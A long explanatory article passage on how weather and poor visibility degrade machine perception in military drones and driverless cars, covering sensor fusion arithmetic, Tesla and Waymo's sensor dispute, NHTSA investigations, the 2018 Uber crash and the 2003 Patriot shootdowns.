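Ukraine depends on small drones to watch the front and to attack anything that moves there. Most of them carry ordinary or infrared cameras, so fog can disrupt both surveillance and attacks. In November 2025, Russian soldiers entered the city of Pokrovsk by road through thick fog, some on motorcycles and in battered cars. In clear weather, drones would have made the trip extremely dangerous. Ukrainian commanders said Russian troops were also using fog to advance farther south, in the Zaporizhzhia region.

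These reports concern surveillance and piloted drones more than recognition software. If the camera records only grey, a person can't find the soldiers either. The Russians also weren't short of men or artillery around Pokrovsk, so fog helped their advance but wasn't the only cause.

Some attack drones have software that takes over for the last few hundred metres. The pilot selects a vehicle, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Fog removes much of this protection against jamming. Suppose jamming begins 400 metres from the vehicle and visibility is 100 metres. The drone must cross 300 metres of jammed air before the software can lock on. At 25 metres a second, it would then have about four seconds to find the vehicle and hit it. Infrared may add some range, as it did for the warm tank, but not enough for the software to lock on from 400 metres.

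### Advice to people and weapons that choose for themselves

The evidence on weather and terrain comes from systems that leave very different decisions to software.

| Evidence | What the software does | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Maven in the Philippines, Ukraine and snow | Marks possible targets | A person |
| Air Force experiment | Labels missiles in a test | Nobody, since there was no attack |
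| Laser-guided bombs in 1991 | Follows a laser spot | The crew |
| Tomahawks in 1991 | Finds the way to a set place | Planners, before launch |
| Ukrainian drones with a final lock | Follows a selected vehicle | The pilot |
| Goalkeeper and Whiplash | Looks for a target and attacks it | The weapon |

Most of the accuracy figures therefore measure a program's advice to a person. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised that people would always make the final decision to shoot, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But the person's role can be small. Manson told Hendrix that people used to act at six points in one unit's targeting process, and that with Maven, computers replaced them at three of these and left them to supervise at a fourth. Kraus quotes an officer who described his agreement with the algorithm as "Accept.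 Accept. Accept." An officer working that quickly is a weak safeguard against errors the program makes with high confidence.

The two American weapons in the table that could select targets themselves are Goalkeeper, an explosive drone launched from a ship, and Whiplash, an armed jet ski. Both would have to recognise enemy ships without help if jamming cut them off in a war with China over Taiwan. Maven's staff tried to adapt their algorithms for drones like these, using a huge collection of pictures of Chinese vessels. In a demonstration for America's most senior military officer, the software recognised a Chinese destroyer.

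Automatic target recognition has done less well outside demonstrations. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says it "has not been successful on these drones". She attributes part of this to late software, disputes between offices and the difficulty of fitting one algorithm to many kinds of drone. Some of the boats also have only one camera, and a single splash of spray on the lens can make the software lose the ship it is following. A second camera would help, unless spray hit both lenses at once.

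Officials told Manson they would accept more errors from such weapons at sea than in a city, because a miss would probably hit water. That reasoning assumes that fishing boats and merchant ships have had time to leave and that none have stayed. The software may not be able to tell one ship from another, so it could attack any that remain.

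## Combining sensors and noticing when they cannot see

Sensor fusion combines readings from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the surroundings, and driverless cars such as Waymo's rely on it. If spray covers all the camera lenses on a drone boat, a radar might still help because it doesn't need a clean lens. How well fusion works depends partly on whether the software can tell which sensors are working properly, and bad weather can stop a sensor from working properly within seconds.

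### Three places to combine the data

Software can combine the data at any of three points between the raw signal and the finished list of objects.

Software can combine the sensors as early as the raw signal. It works out which camera pixel each lidar point falls on, giving the pixel a distance and the point a colour, and a neural network then processes both together. The network can detect a pedestrian from evidence that would be too faint in either sensor alone, such as a few weak lidar returns and a slight smudge in the image. But the sensors must be precisely aligned. If one slips by half a degree, its points shift by about half a metre at a distance of 60 metres, which is enough to place some of a pedestrian's points on the wall behind her.

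Fusion can also happen midway through processing, using learned features. A separate network for each sensor turns its data into a grid of numbers describing the ground around the car. Another network overlays the grids and finds the objects. In training, it also learns how much weight to give each sensor. If lidar was the best sensor in nearly every training scene, the network may rely on it too heavily in fog. Developers can reduce this problem by blanking out one sensor at random during training.

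The last option is to merge finished detections. The camera software might list a cyclist at 31 metres and the radar software an object at 30 metres in nearly the same direction. The fusion software treats them as one object, with the camera's label and the radar's distance and speed. Engineers can easily trace an error to one sensor. The drawback is that each detector discards weak evidence before the merge. If both detectors give a pedestrian a confidence score of 0.35 and the threshold is 0.4, she is on neither list.

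Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in a talk that Waymo processes data from each kind of sensor in a separate system before fusing them, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026). *Architecture Overview*, an unofficial summary of Waymo's publications, describes a network that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time. Both descriptions fit a system that fuses learned features, but they are too brief to rule out that it also merges data at other stages.

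### When the sensors disagree

Suppose the radar shows a stationary car 50 metres ahead and the camera software shows an empty lane. One way to decide which to trust is to consider how often each is wrong.

In this invented case, the radar detects 90 percent of real cars at that distance and reports a car in 5 percent of empty lanes, perhaps because of a ghost or a bridge. In clear air, the camera software finds 99 percent of real cars and invents one in 1 percent of empty lanes. Before either reading, the chance of a car being there is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If the two sensors err independently, the odds after both readings are

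1/9 × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.02

This is a probability of about 2 percent, so the car drives on.

Now suppose there is fog, and the camera software finds only 25 percent of cars at that distance. An empty lane in its output now means very little:

1/9 × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.75 / 0.99) ≈ 1.5

The two readings are the same as before, but the probability is now 60 percent, so the car should brake. If the software doesn't detect the fog, it will use the first calculation and dismiss the radar's correct warning.

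Disagreements about position are easier to resolve. If the camera puts an object at 54 metres, give or take 4, and the radar puts it at 50 metres, give or take 0.5, the usual method weights each reading by one over the square of its error. The radar reading gets 64 times the camera's weight, and the combined estimate is 50.06 metres. This method, too, depends on accurate error estimates for the weather.

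### One in a million or one in a thousand

If three sensors each miss 1 percent of objects, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same object with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that some condition, such as a very dense cloud of spray, blinds all three for 0.1 percent of the time. The probability becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

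or about one in a thousand. The real system is a thousand times worse than the first calculation suggests, and nearly all of its misses come from that one condition. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

A fourth sensor with the same weakness would barely change the result, but one that still detected 80 percent of objects in the spray would cut the figure to about one in 5,000. Noticing the blind periods could help even more. If the software recognised nine out of ten of them and the car reacted safely, the rate of dangerous misses would drop to about one in 10,000.

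Real sensors fall between these extremes. Judging from Zendel and colleagues' driving images, spray often impairs cameras and lidar together, while too much light usually affects only the camera. Lidar is therefore a good backup for a camera facing the sun, but a poorer one behind a lorry on a wet motorway.

The one-in-a-million figure also holds only if the car reacts whenever any one sensor reports an object. The table shows what happens under stricter rules if each sensor independently misses 1 percent of real objects and reports an object in 1 percent of empty places.

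| Sensors that must agree | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% |
| Any two | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| All three | 3% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With the first rule, adding sensors makes the car brake for nothing more often. This is the sound part of Tesla's argument against them.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla's planned robotaxi, the Cybercab, has eight cameras but no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Elon Musk's main stated reasons for this approach are that extra sensors cost money, their readings conflict, and people drive by sight.

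The cost argument against lidar has weakened since 2019, when Musk called lidar "expensive and unnecessary". Many Chinese electric cars now include it as standard, and Waymo (2026) says the streamlined set of sensors in its sixth-generation system lowers costs. Still, cameras alone are cheaper than cameras combined with other sensors, and a small saving per car matters to a company that sells millions of them.

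In an August 2025 post that Teslarati reproduces, Musk asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said the ambiguity increased risk and that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer. As the fog example shows, the system should follow the sensor that is more reliable in the current conditions. Such a system is harder to build than to describe, and a badly designed one could well be worse than a good camera system.

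Musk also said that such conflicts were why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on Phoenix highways since 2024, with an employee at the wheel but not yet with paying customers. CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026) reproduces a Waymo post saying that by February 2026 its driverless service included a growing network of freeways. California's ban in November followed trouble with closed lanes and a police traffic break. Nothing published so far suggests that sensor conflict was the cause.

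Tesla's own cars are a better test of whether removing radar stops false alarms. The company began dropping radar in mid-2021, and complaints of "phantom braking", in which a car slows sharply for no visible reason, started to rise that November. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports about 25,900 incidents and no collisions among about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers typically said their cars slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour within three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

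Removing radar evidently didn't end the false alarms, and may have added some. But Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity affects how many people complain, so false braking may have declined less than the reports did. The decline still suggests that better software can fix some weaknesses of a camera-only system. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard.

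Dolgov partly accepts the argument that cameras can be enough because people drive by sight. Carscoops quotes him as calling cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for roughly human performance or for driver assistance. But people also drive into things in fog, and a system that copies human sight will share some of its limits.

### Waymo's case for lidar and radar

Dolgov objects that a driverless service should be far safer than a human driver, and that with weak sensors the safety gains level off too early. Training cannot enable a system to detect a pedestrian who left no usable trace in the image. He showed an example from a Phoenix dust storm in which lidar made a pedestrian identifiable when the cameras recorded almost nothing.

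After more than 200 million miles of driving, Waymo (2026) called the combination of cameras, lidar and radar indispensable. The company also found that visibility during training was far better with all three than with any of them removed, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's research model EMMA does not use lidar or radar, which the company lists among the obstacles to using it on its own for driving, along with its cost and the small number of images it can process (Fortune, 2025).

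These claims come from a company competing with a rival, and one dust storm is only anecdotal evidence. Independent measurements support part of the case, showing that radar passes through fog that defeats cameras and that lidar works in the dark. But Carscoops overstates lidar's abilities by listing fog among the conditions in which it keeps working, because dense fog impaired lidar more than cameras in Bijelic and colleagues' road tests. For fog, the argument for adding radar is much stronger than for adding lidar.

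The companies' mileage doesn't settle the dispute either. By August 2026 Waymo had driven 220 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla reported 380,000. Americans die in road crashes about once in every 80 million miles, so Tesla's figure is far too small to show how often its driverless cars would kill someone. Waymo's is large enough to help assess its own cars, but they differ from Tesla's in their maps, remote staff and choice of streets as well as their sensors. A fair test would be to remove one sensor from the same car, have the same team retrain the software, and drive the same routes in bad weather. Waymo's training comparison may come close to this, but a reader can't judge it without the numbers.

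According to Electrek (2025), some of Tesla's own engineers agreed with Waymo and tried to persuade Musk to keep radar, but he overruled them.

### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system despite its name, provides the most detailed public evidence of what happens when a camera-only system can't see.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after receiving reports of four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024).

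By the time the evaluation closed on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla installed a degradation detection system when it dropped radar. This software is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

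Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in similar conditions where FSD either didn't detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver too late to react. In each crash, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many of these crashes there were or how many are among the nine.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed in time. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and it implies that the update would have made little difference to the other six.

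NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the stage before it can seek a recall. The new case covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million. NHTSA extended its concern to the updated software and listed six more recent incidents to analyse. When it opened the new case, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In its letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA made 24 requests. It asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document isn't public, so its title is suggestive but proves little. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Removing the chime makes false alerts less annoying but real ones easier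 to miss.

In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla whether several public statements were accurate. In one, Musk replied to a complaint about fog, rain and direct sun by saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla posted that FSD could drive in a whiteout. NHTSA noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, had already asked whether a new function was connected with statements that an update would reduce the need for driver attention.

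Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one on "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). No recall had followed by early December. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla declines to issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one (E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*).

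Nine crashes among millions of cars don't show how dangerous FSD is in fog, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many foggy miles it has driven. The count is probably too low. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, and Senator Markey's office points out in a letter that Tesla receives no automatic report if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment. The investigation examines whether the car detected that it couldn't see and warned the driver in time. It doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

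### How software can detect poor visibility

The simplest check measures **image sharpness**, or how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. For example, the software can square the jump in brightness at an edge. If four neighbouring pixels across the edge of a dark car have values of 20, 20, 80 and 80, the result is 60² = 3,600. In the earlier fog example, the same edge 50 metres away had values of about 82 and 85, which gives 3² = 9. A drop that large across the whole image suggests fog, glare or a dirty lens.

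A blank wall or an empty snowfield has few sharp edges, so the software can mistake a clear view of one for an obscured view. It can reduce these mistakes by comparing the image with those from a few seconds earlier, or by looking for a feature that should be there, such as a pole marked on the map.

Checks for a blocked lens rely on the car's movement. Scenery moves across the image as the car drives, but snow stuck to the lens stays in the same place. If a patch of pixels has hardly changed over 100 metres, something is probably covering it. A car that has just left a parking space has not driven far enough for this check to work well.

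Tesla's Smart Summon, which lets an owner call the car across a car park with a phone, failed to detect blocked cameras at least twice. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two cars that drove through snowy car parks with snow over some or all of their forward cameras, and each hit an empty parked vehicle. The owners could have noticed the obstructed picture on their phones, but neither stopped the car. Tesla released several updates in January 2025 to detect blocked cameras more reliably, and NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor.

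Disagreement between sensors can serve as a warning. If the radar is tracking three vehicles and the camera software lists none, something is wrong, even if the software can't yet tell which objects are real. Something is also wrong if the lidar's farthest road points have moved in from 80 metres to 20. A camera-only car can compare cameras whose views overlap, which should expose mud on one lens. Fog is harder to detect this way because it affects all the cameras similarly.

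All of these checks have to work quickly because recognition, alert and handover must all happen before a crash. In its July letter, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla to state separately how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area once it comes into view, then to issue an alert, and then to hand over control.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

The recognition network often doesn't give low confidence scores when it can't see, partly because of how it calculates those scores.

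Suppose a network gives an object raw scores of 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist. A common formula, softmax, turns these into percentages by raising the number e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing by the total:

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 94 percent

Suppose the object is of a kind that wasn't in the network's training data, and every raw score drops by 3, to 1, −2 and −3. The evidence for each label is much weaker, but the differences between the scores are the same, so the result is again 94 percent for car. The formula only compares the available labels with one another, so its output can't show that none of them fits.

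Many detectors score each label separately or include a "background" option, so every object score can be low. But a network learns to give sensible scores only for scenes like those in its training data, and in an unfamiliar scene the raw scores themselves can be too high. The overconfident Air Force program was processing data from a new sensor and a new viewing angle.

A missed object is worse still, because it has no confidence score. When fog completely hides a stationary car, the network's output shows an empty road, with no doubtful detection for anyone to check.

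Tests for unfamiliar inputs are designed to detect these cases without using the final percentage. One test checks the raw scores before the formula is applied, and would detect the drop of 3 in the example. Another measures how far the scene's learned features are from those of the training scenes. If a feature averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, and the new scene gives 18, the scene is four standard deviations from the average and is suspect. A third runs several separately trained networks and checks whether their outputs agree. This takes more computing, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, such as classifying a foggy road as empty because they were trained in sunshine.

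Unfamiliar things aren't always dangerous. A parade float is new to most networks but easy to see. If a check runs once a second and wrongly raises the alarm 0.1 percent of the time, the driver gets between three and four false warnings an hour and will soon stop taking them seriously. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most of the false warnings, but it would also delay real ones by a couple of seconds while the car keeps moving.

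### Slowing, warning, stopping and suspending service

The mildest response is to slow down until the car can stop within the distance it can see. The shortest detection distance in Lee's fog experiment was 27 metres. With half a second's delay before braking, a car could stop within that distance from about 58 kilometres an hour on dry tarmac, but only from about 37 on packed snow. A false alarm does little harm, so the software can slow the car on weak evidence. However, it needs a good estimate of the visible distance, and driving very slowly on a motorway risks a collision from behind.

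A warning helps only if someone is there to act on it. In driver assistance, that person is the supervising driver, who may need several seconds to take over, so an alert just before impact is almost useless. The car should start slowing when it gives the warning, without waiting for the driver to respond.

A driverless car has to stop itself, preferably off the road. Stopping where it is can block traffic, as one of Waymo's cars did on flooded Oak Street, and on a fast road it can be deadly. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance on were stationary in live lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear whether poor visibility or degradation detection played a part, but the crashes show that stopping whenever in doubt is not safe on every road.

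Suspending service is the only one of these responses that can work before a car meets the problem. Waymo did this in San Francisco on 23 November because of a weather forecast. Suspending service also deals with a kind of common-cause failure that no single car can solve, since a storm affects hundreds of cars running the same software at once. If 300 of them stopped within a few minutes and each needed three minutes of a remote worker's time, a team of 30 would take half an hour to clear them. The drawback is that people lose the service in bad weather, when many of them want it most.

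Tesla's customers own their cars and can switch on FSD whenever it is available. Tesla already changes the software remotely, so it could in principle disable FSD in areas with dense fog or dust, but the drivers would then have to drive through those conditions themselves.

For a weapon, the closest equivalent to stopping is to hold fire. A drone with enough fuel can turn back or circle until the view clears, but a missile in its last few seconds has little time for either. The software in both must distinguish "no civilians detected" from "unable to detect civilians". An ordinary list of detected objects is empty either way, so designers have to add a separate signal for when the system is unable to detect civilians.

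## How a perception error becomes a crash or an attack

A perception error causes harm only if nothing corrects it in time. For a car, the time available depends on its speed and on how far away it detects the object. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) when its software detects a stationary lorry in the lane. The brakes take effect after one second, then slow the car by 6 metres a second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

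v·t + v²/(2a) = 30 × 1 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 105 metres

If fog or glare limits detection to 50 metres, the car travels 30 of those metres before the brakes take effect, and it hits the lorry at about 92 km/h. To stop within 50 metres, it must drive no faster than about 69 km/h.

A longer delay lowers that limit a lot. One second is reasonable for software or an alert driver, but someone who has to look up from a phone and work out what is happening may need three.

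| Object detected at | Highest safe speed, 1-second delay | Highest safe speed, 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 44 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 50 m | 69 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 76 km/h |

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Early detection doesn't help if the software misinterprets what it detects. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

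The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 110 metres away. With a one-second delay and the hardest braking that Uber's software allowed, it could have stopped in about 48 metres.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
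| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, changing several times | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

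At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required braking harder than the software's limit allowed, which triggered a feature called action suppression. For one second, the car delayed emergency braking while the software checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

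When the second was up, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit. The software was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact, so 0.2 seconds before the collision it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The car was a Volvo whose own emergency braking was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because the systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

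### Supervisors who stop watching

The operator in the Uber car looked down six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected the woman, and looked up again with about one second left. The operator's phone was at the bottom of the centre console. She had been looking in that direction for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact.

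The sensors contributed little to this crash, since they detected the woman early and the car recorded no sensor faults. The software mislabelled her, failed to predict her path and delayed braking. The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

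That order is open to question, because Uber had made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works. A company that relies on a person to watch for rare errors has to expect such distraction.

Driver assistance puts ordinary car owners in the same position as the operator, but without the three weeks of training. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 others, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

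Driver assistance systems in general are known to have trouble with stopped vehicles. A car's radar also receives echoes from stationary objects such as signs, bridges and manhole covers. To prevent needless braking, designers often make the software give stationary echoes little weight, but this makes it more likely to miss a parked fire engine. It isn't yet clear whether anything like this happened in the openpilot crashes, or what the drivers were doing.

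A late warning doesn't solve the problem, as some of the low-visibility Tesla crashes showed.

### Braking for nothing

Designers add delays and filters because a car that brakes for a false detection can also cause a crash. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into complaints of such braking by Honda's automatic emergency braking system. When the agency upgraded the investigation in April 2024, it covered about 3 million vehicles, and NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints from drivers. From these and other reports, including those made to Honda, the agency counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related. Carrier Management (2024) gives a higher figure of 2,876 complaints, probably because it includes reports made to Honda.

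NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes another investigation, which covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. It began with 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash.

Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system's limitations. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the fault or described it as normal operation. Some of these cars may have braked for a real object that the driver hadn't noticed, so the number of complaints is not the number of false detections.

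By comparison, none of the Tesla complaints about phantom braking involved a known collision. They concerned adaptive cruise control, which NHTSA treats as separate from emergency braking. The cars slowed but did not stop, and drivers typically overrode the braking with the accelerator.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. If a car brakes suddenly and the driver behind brakes just as hard after a delay, the gap between them shrinks by

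(speed lost by the car in front) × (reaction time of the driver behind)

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car that slows by 15 mph (6.7 metres a second) shortens the gap between them by about 10 metres. A car that brakes from 30 metres a second to a standstill shortens it by 45 metres, which is more than many drivers leave. Software can therefore slow the car gently when the evidence of an object is weak, and brake fully only when it is stronger. This leaves slightly less distance to stop in if the object turns out to be real.

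Regulators face the same trade-off. A US standard will require automatic emergency braking to work at up to 90 mph and to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a range of tests. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031 to comply, two years longer than planned. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking. Setting the software to brake earlier for pedestrians at night could increase false braking unless the sensors or the software also improve.

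### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. They received no reply and fired.

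The newly trained crew had less than a minute to decide and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. They had followed their rules for self-defence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force inquiry had found several causes: the aircraft's IFF had failed, the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too wide, and the rules for firing did not protect friendly aircraft well enough. According to a copy of the inquiry's summary in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, waiting would probably have helped, because the software was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed.

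This was a misclassification, since the radar had detected a real aircraft. The second shootdown, of a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, apparently began with a false detection. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that electromagnetic interference created the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years and led its study of the crews' performance. The events as he describes them were:

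1. After the Tornado was lost, units put their launchers on standby. Their computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would leave until someone returned a launcher to "ready".
2. The false track appeared, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready. He wanted only to prepare.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
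4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been. It found the F-18 instead.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and the design does seem to have been a larger cause than the officer. An order to get ready had become an order to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

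His superiors had also taught crews to trust the machine. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Crews instead practised fixed drills and learned to react quickly. The general who commissioned the study complained of the crews' "absolute trust in automation". In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode.

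The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also pointed out that the batteries rarely faced a real missile. They engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, but they were 18 percent of the American batteries' engagements, because those batteries fired on only 11 targets. Drones are similarly rare compared with birds, which is why most drone alarms turn out to be birds.

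The exact share of blame is still unknown. The board said there was often too little data to establish the causes, and its full report is classified.

In a third incident, a US pilot made the opposite mistake and fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

### The balloon near El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace around El Paso, Texas, and said the closure would last ten days, but reopened it the next morning. Officials initially blamed a Mexican drug cartel's drones. News reports citing unnamed officials then said that US Customs and Border Protection had fired an anti-drone laser borrowed from the military at what turned out to be a party balloon.

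No public account explains who or what identified the balloon as a drone. A foil balloon can return a strong radar echo and may drift at the speed of a slow drone, but it has no rotors, so a radar close enough to detect rotor blades could help tell them apart. The operators may have had no such radar, or they may have ignored its output. They may also have identified the balloon by eye from a camera image, without recognition software. In June, New Mexico congressman Gabe Vasquez was still trying to make the Pentagon report on its coordination with the border agency's parent department (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

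*Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) reports that the FAA closed Texas airspace twice within a month because of lasers. A beam that misses its target continues into the sky, where it could endanger an aircraft. In the second case, members of Congress said the military had shot down a drone that belonged to the border agency. If so, the software or crew may have correctly identified it as a drone and been wrong only about whose it was. Better shape recognition would not have prevented that, but a working identification signal or a phone call might have.

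The military has kept using lasers at the border. By early September it had shot down 11 drones there in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*. Judging how well the crews now identify their targets would also require the number of shots at other objects.

### The rising moon and the sunlit clouds

A false alarm during the Cold War could have had far worse results. On 5 October 1960, a new American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the Moon rising over Norway and reported what looked like a large Soviet missile attack.

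The Moon is far beyond the range of any missile, but the timing of radar pulses can make it appear much closer. If a radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds, an echo from anything within 6,000 kilometres returns before the next pulse, so the radar measures the distance correctly. When the Moon is 387,000 kilometres away, its echo returns after 2.58 seconds, by which time the radar has sent 64 more pulses. The software matches the echo with the latest pulse, sent 0.02 seconds earlier, and calculates a distance of 3,000 kilometres.

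Officers at the air-defence headquarters in Colorado doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. They looked for confirmation of an attack and found none.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, and rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellite's view in a way its designers had not allowed for. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only several minutes after launch, later showed no missiles.

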